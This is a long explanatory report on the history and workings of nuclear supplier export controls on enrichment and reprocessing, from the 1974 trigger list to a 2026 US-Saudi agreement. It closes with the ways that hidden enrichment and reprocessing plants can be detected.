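Until the mid-1970s, suppliers had no common rule that treated an enrichment or reprocessing plant differently from a reactor. The NPT requires IAEA safeguards on nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons, but it does not discourage any sale that meets this condition. It covers equipment but does not mention technology, such as designs and know-how, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). A company could therefore sell plans for an enrichment plant to a country outside the treaty without the treaty requiring safeguards on whatever the buyer built from them.

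The NPT also left open which equipment it covered. According to the United Nations (2000), 15 supplier states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to settle this, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger. The Zangger Committee's trigger list appeared in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974). It already included reprocessing plants and enrichment equipment, alongside reactors, fuel fabrication plants, heavy water and graphite. Before exporting any of these to a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the NPT, a government would require a promise that the nuclear material involved would not be used in explosives, and would ensure that IAEA safeguards covered it. The same conditions applied to a whole reprocessing plant and to a set of reactor control rods. The list covered neither technology nor heavy water production plants.

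Ten governments announced that they would follow the list. France, which had refused to sign the NPT, was not one of them. In March 1974 an American government committee warned that other suppliers might ignore the list if they expected France to sell the same items without safeguards.

### Three planned sales

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that ran with American heavy water. At the time, West Germany and France were negotiating to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to three other countries.

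West Germany's deal was the largest. On 27 June 1975 it agreed to build eight power reactors in Brazil and to supply technology for the full fuel cycle, for about 12 billion Deutschmarks. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021) describes it as the largest single export in German history. According to *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State*, Brazil had turned to West Germany partly because the United States would not sell it enrichment or reprocessing technology and, the Brazilians said, could not guarantee fuel deliveries. West Germany held back the centrifuge as too sensitive and offered a less proven enrichment process, the jet nozzle.

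The United States asked West Germany to wait until suppliers had discussed common rules. In March 1975 the West German ambassador replied that the "legitimate interests of our nuclear industry" ruled out further delay, according to the State Department's *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy*. Fred Iklé, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, doubted that Brazil had an economic reason to reprocess. The United States, with more than fifty reactors, had no reprocessing plant in operation.

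By November 1978 the estimated cost of the reactors had tripled to $15 billion, and the two countries had cut the enrichment and reprocessing plants to demonstration and pilot scale. The CIA's *The Brazil-FRG Nuclear Accord* (1978) blames rising prices, uncertain technology and disputes over how much know-how West Germany had promised. The agency thought American pressure would only make Brazil more determined to go ahead.

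South Korea wanted a pilot reprocessing plant from France. Its president, Park Chung-hee, had authorised work on nuclear weapons technology in late 1974, according to a CIA report discussed in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. France required IAEA safeguards on the plant, but American officials wrote in a paper now in the National Security Archive that these were not enough, because South Korea would still have a source of weapon-grade plutonium if it ever ended them.

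The United States and Canada pressured Seoul through the reactors it also wanted to buy. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* describes a plan to warn Seoul that it could lose an American loan for a power reactor. Canada refused to sell its own reactors unless Seoul gave up the reprocessing plant, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). When the South Korean government asked why it could not have a plant that other countries had, the American ambassador replied that Korea was divided and that the plant would affect the balance of power, The Korea Times (2008) reports.

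Park ended the talks with France in January 1976. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, had cabled American diplomats that he did not object to France selling South Korea reactors or fuel fabrication. He wanted to stop only the reprocessing plant.

Pakistan held out longer. It had been negotiating with France since 1970 and had accepted safeguards on its plant. In March 1976 Kissinger wrote to the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, about the sale. Sauvagnargues replied that the sale followed the principles suppliers had just agreed in London and that he saw no reason not to sign that week, according to the State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1976). In May President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing said on American television that the sale had "all possible guarantees" against military use, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported.

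France backed out in 1978 because it feared Pakistan would use the plant to make weapons, according to a news report on DefenceTalk. It refused to announce the cancellation for fear of controversy at home, as the State Department's *Smith-Jacomet Meeting* (1978) records, and French civil engineers were still at the site that November. By then Pakistan was also trying to enrich uranium with the stolen Urenco designs, so it still had a possible route to a bomb without the French plant.

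### Bringing France to London

In August 1974, before the public knew of any of these deals, Kissinger decided to seek common export rules. He thought other countries had at least as much to fear from proliferation, and said he did not want the United States to "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote". His advisers offered him a choice between a large public conference and a discreet meeting of the most advanced suppliers, and he chose the latter.

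The American proposal had five points. Buyers would give up nuclear explosions of any kind, including those described as peaceful, and accept IAEA safeguards on what they bought. Suppliers would apply special restraints to enrichment and reprocessing, cooperate on physical security, and set stricter conditions for exports to unstable regions.

West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without France, so France's answer mattered most. The State Department's *French Views on Coordination of Nuclear Export Policy* (1974) records the objections the French raised that November. Bertrand Goldschmidt, of the French atomic energy commission, said that reprocessing technology had been public since the mid-1950s and that 20 to 25 countries could already build a plant on their own. A foreign ministry official argued that special restraints would discriminate against less industrialised countries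 and in effect force the NPT's restrictions on them.

Goldschmidt was right that suppliers could not make published chemistry secret again. But refusing to sell a reprocessing plant can still cause delay, because a country that is able to build its own may need years to do it and may decide not to try. South Korea gave up its planned purchase of a French plant without building its own in the meantime.

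France agreed to attend in April 1975, on condition that the group decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and keep its meetings confidential. Kissinger accepted these terms in writing. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany met in London on 23 April. The group became known as the London Club, and later as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Elliott and Lodal reported to Kissinger that the seven had broadly agreed on most of the American points and disagreed seriously only over enrichment and reprocessing.

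### Why the suppliers settled for restraint

After the first meeting, the Americans circulated a draft, the State Department's *Discussion Paper Prepared by the Verification Panel Working Group*. It would have allowed the export of an enrichment or reprocessing plant only if the plant was multinational and the supplier's government took part in its policy decisions and technical operations. A supplier could make an exception only after consulting the other suppliers.

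By September American officials had concluded that they could not get this. Elliott and Lodal considered holding out for mandatory supplier involvement, safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities and a ban on selling the two technologies to sensitive regions. They thought most of the other suppliers would support some or all of these demands. But American nuclear exports gave the United States little leverage over France or West Germany, and it had promised not to isolate France. If it insisted, the talks could collapse.

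They warned Kissinger that the weaker agreement would still permit the sales to Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan, and that the public had come to expect a ban or near-ban. Kissinger approved the compromise. In November 1975 the seven agreed on guidelines that asked suppliers only to "exercise restraint" and to encourage multinational plants.

The other main dispute was between Canada and France. Canada wanted "full-scope" safeguards, meaning that a supplier would sell nuclear items only to a country that put all its nuclear facilities under inspection. France was willing to require safeguards only on what it sold. It argued that demanding more was "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations" on countries that had chosen to stay out of the treaty, as France had. French officials said that safeguards on all material produced in an exported plant would be the practical equivalent of Canada's proposal,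 but inspectors would still have had no right to enter a second plant that the buyer built with its own technology.

A supplier could also lose a sale by insisting on full-scope safeguards. West Germany had tried and failed to get Brazil to accept them, according to the State Department's *Telegram 69772 From the Department of State to the Embassy*. The original American proposal had included them for sensitive exports, but the United States stayed out of the dispute to keep France in the group. Canada gave way, and France agreed only that the suppliers could reconsider the question later.

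In 1977, after the group had grown to 15 members and the Carter administration had adopted Canada's position, Britain and the Soviet Union proposed an amendment requiring full-scope safeguards. Most delegations supported it, according to *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023), a summary of a British government file. France and West Germany remained opposed, and France talked of withdrawing. The group stopped meeting in 1978, partly because of this disagreement.

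Even so, the talks seem to have led governments to go further than the text required. *Memorandum From David Elliott and John Marcum of the National Security Council* told the White House that the guidelines would not prevent another deal like Brazil's, but also reported that France had apparently decided against future exports of reprocessing technology. During 1976 most members, including France, were receptive to an American call for a long-term halt to such exports, though West Germany was uneasy because of its contract with Brazil. President Ford made the call public that October.

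### How the guidelines worked

The 15 governments sent their guidelines to the IAEA in January 1978, and the agency published them the following month as INFCIRC/254, *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978). The guidelines were a statement of common policy, not a treaty, and each government applied them through its own export laws. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland admitted they did not yet have the laws to apply the rules on technology.

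The trigger list was mostly the Zangger Committee's, with heavy-water plants and separate criteria for technology added. It covered uranium, thorium and plutonium above small quantities; reactors and their main components; heavy water and graphite for reactors; and plants for fuel fabrication, enrichment and reprocessing. It did not cover mining equipment, conversion plants or dual-use goods (ordinary industrial equipment that a nuclear plant could use).

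Exporting a listed item to any state without nuclear weapons triggered basic conditions. The buyer's government had to accept IAEA safeguards, protect the item against theft and sabotage, and formally promise not to use it for any nuclear explosive. If the buyer passed the item on, the next recipient had to give the same assurances.

The guidelines then added stricter conditions for three kinds of plant. Heavy-water plants were included because heavy-water reactors can produce plutonium from unenriched uranium.

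| Condition | Reactor | Heavy-water plant | Reprocessing plant | Enrichment plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful-use promise, physical protection and safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards on later plants built with the same technology | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier's consent before the buyer passes it on | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier encourages multinational or supplier involvement | No | No | Yes | Yes |
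| Supplier's consent before the plant makes HEU | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Yes |

Most of the extra conditions deal with copying, because safeguards on an enrichment or reprocessing plant would achieve little if the buyer could make bomb material in an uninspected copy.

The guidelines also covered the plutonium in spent fuel. Suppliers of nuclear material, or of plants that produce weapons-usable material, were to try to reach agreement with the buyer on where it would be reprocessed and stored. The American draft had made this agreement a condition of sale, but under the final text suppliers were to seek it only "whenever appropriate and practicable".

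### A pressure vessel and a centrifuge

Suppose a company wants to export a reactor pressure vessel, the steel container that holds the core, to a country without nuclear weapons. The vessel is on the trigger list because it is specially designed for a reactor. The exporter's government asks for the basic assurances and confirms that IAEA safeguards will apply. The buyer can later resell the vessel without the supplier's consent if the new owner gives the same assurances. If the buyer's engineers study the vessel and build a second reactor, the guidelines do not require safeguards on that reactor.

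Now suppose the company exports centrifuge assemblies. The same basic conditions apply, but the guidelines also class the assemblies as a "major critical component" of an enrichment plant. The supplier should exercise restraint, which could mean refusing the sale. If it goes ahead, it should encourage the buyer to accept the supplier's involvement or a multinational plant instead of a purely national one. The buyer needs the supplier's consent to pass the assemblies on. If the supplier provided the plant or its technology, the buyer also needs consent to enrich uranium above 20 percent.

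The buyer must also accept safeguards on any other centrifuge plant it builds during a period of at least 20 years after the first one starts up. If the first plant opened in 1985, any centrifuge plant that opened in the same country before 2005 would count as a copy, even if its engineers insisted they had designed it themselves, so the IAEA and the supplier did not have to prove where the design came from. The 20 years limited only this automatic presumption of copying, and safeguards on the second plant would continue after 2005.

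The presumption applied only to plants that used the same process as the imported one. It would not have covered centrifuges built by a country that had imported a jet-nozzle plant, and Brazil later developed centrifuges of its own. The definition of technology also excluded anything already published in books and journals, including much of what Goldschmidt had said was public. George Vest, the American official who led the negotiations, acknowledged that the guidelines could not prevent a country from developing its own nuclear weapons capability.

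### The charge of a cartel

French diplomats had worried from the start that countries without a nuclear industry would see the group as a cartel of the nuclear "haves". The secrecy France had asked for made this worse. When a member of the British Parliament asked about the London talks in November 1975, the minister replied that they were confidential and gave no details, according to Hansard (1975).

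Iran, although it belonged to the NPT, also objected to American terms. According to the State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Working Group*, Iran wanted its own complete fuel cycle, including enrichment, and did not want the United States to have a veto over reprocessing. Even Italy, one of the suppliers, stated in its letter to the IAEA that the guidelines could not limit its rights under Article IV of the NPT, which protects the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

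The suppliers answered that they supported nuclear power but wanted to take safeguards "from the field of commercial competition". Without common rules, a supplier that insisted on strict safeguards could lose a contract to one with weaker conditions. In December 1975 their working group also agreed that no supplier should use its right of consent for commercial advantage, according to *Page 30 from FCO 66759* (2023). The State Department was reluctant to publish guidelines that lacked full-scope safeguards, but it agreed to do so in 1977, largely to dispel fears of a "secret cartel".

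Suppliers went on competing to sell reactors, and France lost contracts because of its restraint. These facts are a reasonable answer to the charge that suppliers were acting for profit, but commercial interests did play some part. In July 1974, Kissinger's advisers expected France to cooperate partly because the spread of enrichment would undermine its investment in enrichment plants.

The suppliers had no comparable answer to the charge of unequal treatment. The guidelines did not stop any of them from building enrichment or reprocessing plants at home, including West Germany and Japan, which had no nuclear weapons. Another country without nuclear weapons could join the NPT, accept inspection of all its nuclear facilities, and still find no supplier willing to sell it such a plant.

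## Restraint on enrichment and reprocessing transfers since 1978

The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet for thirteen years after publishing its 1978 guidelines. Its members had promised to "exercise restraint" over enrichment and reprocessing transfers, and each government decided for itself what that meant. The group later tightened its rules, mainly in response to Iraq's secret enrichment programme and A. Q. Khan's trade in centrifuges. It now has 48 members, and its guidelines set conditions that a buyer of either technology should meet.

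### Iraq and the dual-use list

After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium in secret, although it belonged to the NPT and accepted inspections. Iraq had bought machine tools, materials and electronics from companies in several countries, rather than a complete enrichment plant. The trigger list did not cover much of this equipment because it had ordinary industrial uses.

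The suppliers met again in 1991, and the next year they adopted a second list for dual-use goods. Because most buyers of these goods have nothing to do with nuclear work, the exporting government judges each sale. It should refuse if it sees an unacceptable risk that the goods will be used in weapons work or in a nuclear plant that the IAEA does not inspect. Members tell each other about their refusals, so a buyer cannot simply try the next supplier.

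In 1992 the group also adopted the rule Canada had wanted in 1975, which made full-scope safeguards a condition for exporting anything on the trigger list. Members did not always follow it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), Russia exported nuclear equipment to India, and then China exported nuclear equipment to Pakistan, although neither India nor Pakistan had full-scope safeguards. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from the rule.

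### The Khan network

From the late 1980s, Khan and his associates sold Iran, Libya and North Korea centrifuge designs and parts derived from technology he had stolen from Urenco. Pakistan did not belong to the suppliers' group and had not agreed to its guidelines. The network also had parts made in Malaysia and shipped goods through Dubai, both outside the group. Some of its contractors worked in member states, including Germany, Switzerland and South Africa, where export controls failed to stop them.

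In October 2003 American and European authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Two months later the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires all states to control exports that could help spread nuclear weapons.

Restraint by suppliers works only while no one else can sell the technology. Once Pakistan could build centrifuges, there was a seller outside the group. Even so, Khan's customers did not get working plants quickly. Libya had ordered about 10,000 centrifuges but had not enriched any uranium when it abandoned its program, and Iran took almost two decades to get a plant working.

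### From a proposed ban to criteria

A week after Khan's confession, President George W. Bush proposed a much simpler rule, under which suppliers would refuse to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to any state that did not already have "full-scale, functioning" plants. In 2004 the Group of Eight, an informal club of large economies, agreed to halt new transfers for one year, and it renewed the halt several times. But the suppliers' group, which decides by consensus, never adopted Bush's rule.

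Canada, one of the largest uranium producers, wanted to keep the option of enriching its own uranium. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa also resisted a permanent division between states with the technology and states without it. France proposed conditions that any state could meet in principle, and the United States accepted this approach in 2008.

The members then argued about the conditions for almost three more years. Under an earlier draft, suppliers were to consider whether a sale would affect regional stability and whether the buyer had a convincing civil reason for it. Turkey objected that such tests were subjective, and the final text leaves "any relevant factors" to each supplier's discretion. In *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade*, Hibbs (2011) describes the result as a compromise with states that feared discrimination by the few countries that do nearly all the world's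 commercial enrichment and reprocessing.

Under paragraph 6 of the guidelines adopted in June 2011, suppliers should not authorise a transfer of enrichment or reprocessing technology unless the buyer meets all of these criteria:

- It belongs to the NPT and fully complies with it.
- It is not the subject of an unresolved IAEA finding that it has broken its safeguards agreement.
- It follows the group's guidelines and has reported to the Security Council that it has effective export controls.
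- It has an agreement with the supplier's government that covers peaceful use, permanent safeguards and resale.
- It has promised the supplier to protect the plant and material to agreed standards.
- It has committed itself to the IAEA's safety standards.

The first criterion rules out India, Pakistan and Israel. A Reuters report carried in the Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Suppliers Tighten Trade Rules* (2011) predicted that this would irritate India, which had won its exemption only three years earlier.

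Paragraph 6 also covers the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look for undeclared activity. The United States wanted to make the protocol a firm condition, but Argentina, Brazil and South Africa objected. According to Pretorius (2013), much American commentary at the time treated South Africa's objection as odd for a country proud of having given up its own nuclear weapons. The compromise requires a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol or, "pending this", other suitable safeguards agreements with the IAEA, including a regional system for accounting for nuclear material. Argentina and Brazil already had such a system, under which they inspect each other, so they qualify without the protocol. The text sets no deadline for them to adopt it.

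### The black-box condition

Paragraph 7 sets extra conditions for enrichment. The buyer should agree not to use the plant, or any plant based on the same technology, to enrich uranium above 20 percent. For methods that had worked on a significant scale by the end of 2008, suppliers should avoid handing over design and manufacturing know-how and provide equipment only on terms that prevent the buyer from copying it. The supplier may share what the buyer needs for safety and regulation, as long as this does not reveal how to make the machines.

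This type of sale is called a black-box transfer. The supplier makes the centrifuges at home, installs them with its own staff and keeps the host's staff away from anything that would reveal the design. The host gets enriched uranium and perhaps a share of the profits. Urenco's centrifuges run on such terms in New Mexico and at France's Georges Besse II plant. The United States and France already had nuclear weapons and decades of enrichment experience, so they had little reason to copy the machines for a bomb. Both cases are therefore weak evidence of how the arrangement would work in a country new to enrichment.

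Paragraph 7 does not extend the black-box condition to reprocessing, where it would achieve less because the basic chemistry has been public since the 1950s.

### What suppliers offer in place of the technology

Most countries with reactors buy enriched uranium or finished fuel under long-term contracts. Russia's Rosatom prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel. Russia also agreed to take back the spent fuel from Iran's Bushehr reactor, so that Iran would have none to reprocess.

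A fuel bank is meant to supply countries whose usual supplier has cut them off for political reasons. The IAEA owns one in Kazakhstan that holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, delivered in 2019. A country can buy from it without renouncing enrichment, provided its commercial supply has failed and the IAEA has no unresolved questions about the country's safeguards. Russia keeps a separate reserve of about 120 tonnes at Angarsk for the same purpose, and the United States has set aside low-enriched uranium made from surplus highly enriched uranium.

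The IAEA's bank would supply the 1,000-megawatt reactor described earlier for three to four years, which is probably long enough to find another supplier. The four reactors in the United Arab Emirates, which total about 5,600 megawatts, would use the same amount in roughly eight months. The bank stores uranium hexafluoride, so a customer would still need a company willing to turn it into fuel for its type of reactor. The bank is a useful backup for a small nuclear programme, but it would not reassure a government that expects a long embargo.

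A multinational plant would give a country a share in the business as well as a supply of fuel. In 2005 an IAEA expert group chaired by Bruno Pellaud, the agency's former safeguards chief, examined several versions, from joint ownership of existing plants to new regional ones. Urenco works well for its three founding governments, but owning a share in Eurodif or Angarsk did not protect customers from political disputes.

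The United States went furthest in its 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates, known as the "gold standard", in which the Emirates gave up both enrichment and reprocessing on their territory and accepted the Additional Protocol. The Emirates lost little, since they had neither kind of plant and could easily buy enrichment. The agreement also lets them ask to renegotiate if another country in the region gets better terms. Taiwan accepted the same ban in 2014, but Vietnam did not.

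### The US-Saudi agreement

Saudi Arabia refused those terms for more than a decade. It plans two large power reactors and has said since 2023 that it wants the whole fuel cycle, including enriched uranium for export. Its energy case for enrichment is weak because it has no power reactors yet and because a joint report by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency called some of its uranium deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would do the same as soon as possible.

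The two governments announced in November 2025 that they had completed negotiations, and they signed the agreement in July 2026. It would last for 30 years. The Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that opposes the deal, has published a detailed account of the text and the documents sent to Congress.

The agreement provides for a two-year joint study of enrichment and conversion, to start as soon as the agreement takes effect. The study will consider the commercial case, the risk of proliferation and which technologies the United States could develop and later install in Saudi Arabia. Enrichment under the agreement can start only if both governments then agree in writing. It would be limited to 5 percent at first and could rise to 20 percent after a second joint study.

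Two side letters remain classified. Press reports suggest that one gives American companies a favoured position. The Wall Street Journal reported that the United States might build and run a black-box plant if the study supports it. If it does not, Saudi Arabia could develop enrichment alone or with another supplier after ten years. The published text does not settle either point, although both affect how much control the United States would have.

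The agreement does not require the Additional Protocol. A separate bilateral agreement gives the IAEA some extra rights, but only at "covered sites", where the two countries work together. Inspectors could visit these at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already on site. The table compares the main terms.

| Inspectors' access | Additional Protocol | US-Saudi bilateral agreement |
|---|---|---|
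| Short-notice visits | Yes | Yes, at covered sites |
| Environmental samples | At particular sites and over wide areas | At covered sites only |
| Centrifuge research that uses no nuclear material | Yes | Not if Saudi Arabia does it alone |
| Uranium mines and mills | Yes | Not if Saudi Arabia runs them alone |
| Sites that the state has not declared | Yes, to resolve questions | No clear right of access |

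If a visit to a covered site leaves a question open, the United States and Saudi Arabia must consult the IAEA about how to resolve it, but they do not have to let inspectors go elsewhere.

### The case for the agreement

The Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises American companies billions of dollars of business and claims that the deal upholds "the highest standards" of non-proliferation. The second claim is hard to defend because the Emirati agreement is plainly stricter.

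Nephew (2026), a former American negotiator with Iran, criticised the U.S.-Saudi nuclear deal when only press reports were available, but thinks the published text manages enrichment "reasonably well" (*The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*). The text requires American consent for most Saudi nuclear projects, which amounts to a veto. It also bars the transfer of "restricted data", a legal category that includes information about how to enrich uranium, so any American plant would have to keep its enrichment technology hidden from the Saudis. Because the study also covers conversion, Nephew expects that Saudi Arabia will not be free to make large amounts of feed material that could supply a secret plant.

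Supporters also argue that if the United States refuses, Russia or China will sell Saudi Arabia the same technology with weaker conditions. Russia's and China's earlier exports to India and Pakistan are a reason to take this seriously. But neither has yet supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, though both have worked with it on other nuclear projects. The Arms Control Association also points out that a company like Rosatom earns more if its customers keep buying fuel. The threat of a rival supplier seems more credible for reactors, which both countries want to sell, than for enrichment plants.

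### The case against it

Opponents doubt that a black-box plant would keep its technology secret. The Saudi nuclear regulator might need technical details, and information could leak during the joint study or when Saudi Arabia describes the plant to the IAEA. A future Saudi government could also seize the plant. The legal ban on sharing restricted data binds Americans, so it would help little once someone else had the machines.

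The 5 percent limit is less reassuring than Nephew suggests, because it does not by itself restrict the size of the plant or its uranium stock. A plant large enough to fuel one reactor could in theory turn uranium enriched to 5 percent into one significant quantity of HEU in about four days.

The lack of an Additional Protocol makes both problems worse. The black box is meant to stop Saudi Arabia from learning how to build centrifuges. If the Saudis learned anyway, they could build a second plant in secret, and the protocol would give inspectors their best chance of finding it. Without the protocol, the arrangement depends heavily on keeping the technology secret, and secrecy failed to protect Urenco's designs in the 1970s.

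The deal is also hard to reconcile with the 2011 guidelines. The Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (2026) reports that the United States led the effort to tighten them. American lawyers could argue that the bilateral agreement counts as "appropriate safeguards", since the IAEA would carry it out and its Board would have to approve it. But the guidelines allow such substitutes only "pending" the Additional Protocol, which Saudi Arabia has refused to adopt, and they mention a regional accounting system, which Saudi Arabia does not have. The American government's assessment found that Saudi Arabia "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations", so it would probably fail the third criterion too. The guidelines are not binding. The United States would also not depart from them until it transferred the technology, so Saudi Arabia still has time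 to meet the conditions.

Other countries may want the same terms as Saudi Arabia. The Emirates could invoke their renegotiation clause. Iran has long refused limits that do not apply to others, and it would have a stronger argument against the 15-to-20-year suspension of enrichment that Trump has suggested. This objection would hold even if Saudi Arabia never misused a plant, and it would be the hardest to answer with better technical controls.

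### The vote in Congress

Trump sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August. It can take effect after a review period of 90 days in session unless Congress passes a resolution to block it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who recommended the deal, had earlier co-written a Senate bill that would have required Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol and give up both enrichment and reprocessing. His co-author, Ed Markey, and another Democratic senator, Jeff Merkley, are now sponsoring a resolution to block the agreement, which they called "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race" (Zengerle, 2026, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*).

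The Senate was due to vote on 8 December on whether to take up the resolution, according to WGAU's *Senate vote will test support for Trump’s nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026). A simple majority would advance it, but the Republican-controlled House might not consider it and Trump would almost certainly veto it. As of 8 December, the agreement was due to take effect on 14 December, provided the two governments exchanged notes confirming that they had met its requirements.

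The White House has added the condition, not in the text, that Saudi Arabia first recognise Israel by joining the Abraham Accords. Saudi Arabia has long said it would do this only in return for a clear path to a Palestinian state. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and the new Congress could make the agreement difficult to carry out even after it takes effect, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states.

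### How much restraint has achieved

Since 1978 no member of the suppliers' group appears to have openly agreed to and completed the sale of a commercial-scale enrichment or reprocessing plant to a country that had neither. In the mid-1970s, by contrast, West Germany and France were negotiating three such sales at once. The United States has never transferred either technology to a state without nuclear weapons.

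It is much harder to say how many countries would have plants today without this restraint. Enrichment plants could be rare largely because they are expensive and the market is well supplied, since conversion plants are also rare and no such restraint applies to them. Many governments were also under American pressure, or had joined the NPT and did not want a bomb. But some may never have asked for a plant because they expected a refusal, and those cases leave no record.

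Better evidence comes from sales that suppliers agreed or nearly agreed to and then dropped. These include the French plants for South Korea and Pakistan, and a Russian centrifuge plant for Iran. Russia's atomic energy minister signed a protocol in January 1995 that provided for talks on the centrifuge plant, but President Boris Yeltsin cancelled that part a few months later, after American objections. Pakistan and Iran both went on to enrich uranium anyway. Restraint denied them the easiest way to get a plant, but it did not stop them from wanting one, and it could not prevent theft or sales from outside the group.

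Delay can still help if a country's circumstances change in the meantime. South Korea gave up its French reprocessing plant in 1976, when its president wanted nuclear weapons technology. It has since become a democracy with a large nuclear industry under IAEA inspection. In November 2025 Trump dropped long-standing American opposition to South Korean enrichment, and the two governments are now negotiating the scope of a programme that would not use American technology.

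## Detecting hidden enrichment and reprocessing plants

The delay that suppliers can impose on a state is most useful if other governments find out in time when it builds its own enrichment or reprocessing plant. Inspecting declared sites is not enough to reveal one. According to the National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), inspectors can verify declared stocks with high confidence, but a state could still hold undeclared material or produce it in secret. Glaser, Walker and Patton (2016) point out in *Detecting Undeclared Reprocessing and Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* that the IAEA has to prove a negative to conclude that a country has no hidden plant.

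### What each kind of plant gives away

The table shows what satellites and environmental samples could reveal, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2007*. Calutrons, an old enrichment technology, separate isotopes with large magnets.

| Plant | Satellite photographs | Satellite heat images | Samples taken near the site | Samples taken over a wide area |
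|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reprocessing | No | No | Yes | Large plants only |
| Conversion | No | No | Yes | Large plants only |
| Calutrons | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gaseous diffusion | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| Centrifuges | No | No | Unlikely | No |

The plutonium route is easier to detect than the enrichment route, mainly because it requires a reactor. Satellites can detect vapour rising from a reactor's cooling towers and warm water flowing into a river or the sea. Inspectors also track spent fuel in NPT members without nuclear weapons, so a secret reprocessing plant there would need either fuel missing from the accounts or a secret reactor.

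A reactor under construction gives off no heat. Syria worked for several years on a building at al-Kibar before Israel bombed it in 2007. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor. Nobody has publicly identified a reprocessing plant for its fuel.

Enrichment used to be easy to see as well. A diffusion plant uses about 10,000 watts per square metre of floor, according to Wood and colleagues. A typical centrifuge plant uses about 160, roughly as much as a building where people prepare food, so it cannot be identified from heat images. A large AI data centre is closer to a diffusion plant than to a centrifuge plant in power use per square metre.

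Centrifuge plants also leak very little, because the gas in most of their pipes is below atmospheric pressure. Each year, the air released from Urenco's large plant at Gronau in Germany contains as much radioactivity as 2 grams of natural uranium, and most of that uranium was already in the air the plant drew in. The uranium concentration at the site fence is no higher than elsewhere in the region. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, knew of no public method for identifying a centrifuge plant from more than a few kilometres away. Methods that work only within that range can help check a suspected site, but they are not practical for searching a whole country.

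A 1960 Union Carbide study, published by the National Security Archive, said that a small centrifuge plant would fit in a building of "modest dimensions" and be hard to detect, especially in an industrial country. Commercial operators later replaced diffusion with centrifuges to save electricity, which made the cheapest form of enrichment also the hardest to detect.

### Krypton-85

Reprocessing plants have no distinctive heat signature either, but they release krypton-85, a gas that can travel a long way. It forms in reactor fuel along with plutonium and escapes when the plant cuts the fuel open. It hardly reacts with anything, does not wash out in rain, and has a half-life of 10.8 years. Nuclear fission is the only significant source of it in the air.

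Western governments used krypton-85 to detect reprocessing early in the Cold War. *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* (Schoeppner, 2018) describes British Canberra bombers that flew over the Soviet Union, usually above 6 kilometres, and pumped air into pressure bottles for analysis in Britain. In the 1980s, American scientists outside government estimated how much plutonium the Soviet Union had separated in total. They took published measurements of krypton-85 in the northern hemisphere, subtracted the known American contribution and corrected for decay.

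From 1985 to 1988, scientists tested how well air sampling could detect a small reprocessing plant by taking weekly samples at several distances from the German pilot plant at Karlsruhe. When the plant separated about 4 kilograms of plutonium a week, or half a significant quantity, they detected the reprocessing in 80 to 90 percent of samples taken within a kilometre of the fence. The rate was 70 percent at 5 kilometres, 40 percent at 39 kilometres and 15 percent at 130 kilometres. Up to 5 percent of the detections came when Karlsruhe was releasing nothing, probably because of gas from the large French and British plants.

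The other test took place in Japan, where a research institute 60 kilometres from the Tokai reprocessing plant recorded krypton-85 from 1995 to 2001. The larger peaks in its record matched the plant's releases and stopped while Tokai was closed between 1997 and 2000. The International Panel on Fissile Materials calculates that the station would have had a high chance of detecting the separation of one significant quantity over a few months. Conditions were unusually good because no other reprocessing plant was operating in the region at the time.

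In both tests the scientists knew where the plant was. Finding an unknown plant is much harder because more than seventy years of reprocessing have left krypton-85 throughout the atmosphere. The amount rose until about 2005 and has been roughly stable since. Against this background, gas from a small plant is undetectable by the time it has travelled a few hundred kilometres.

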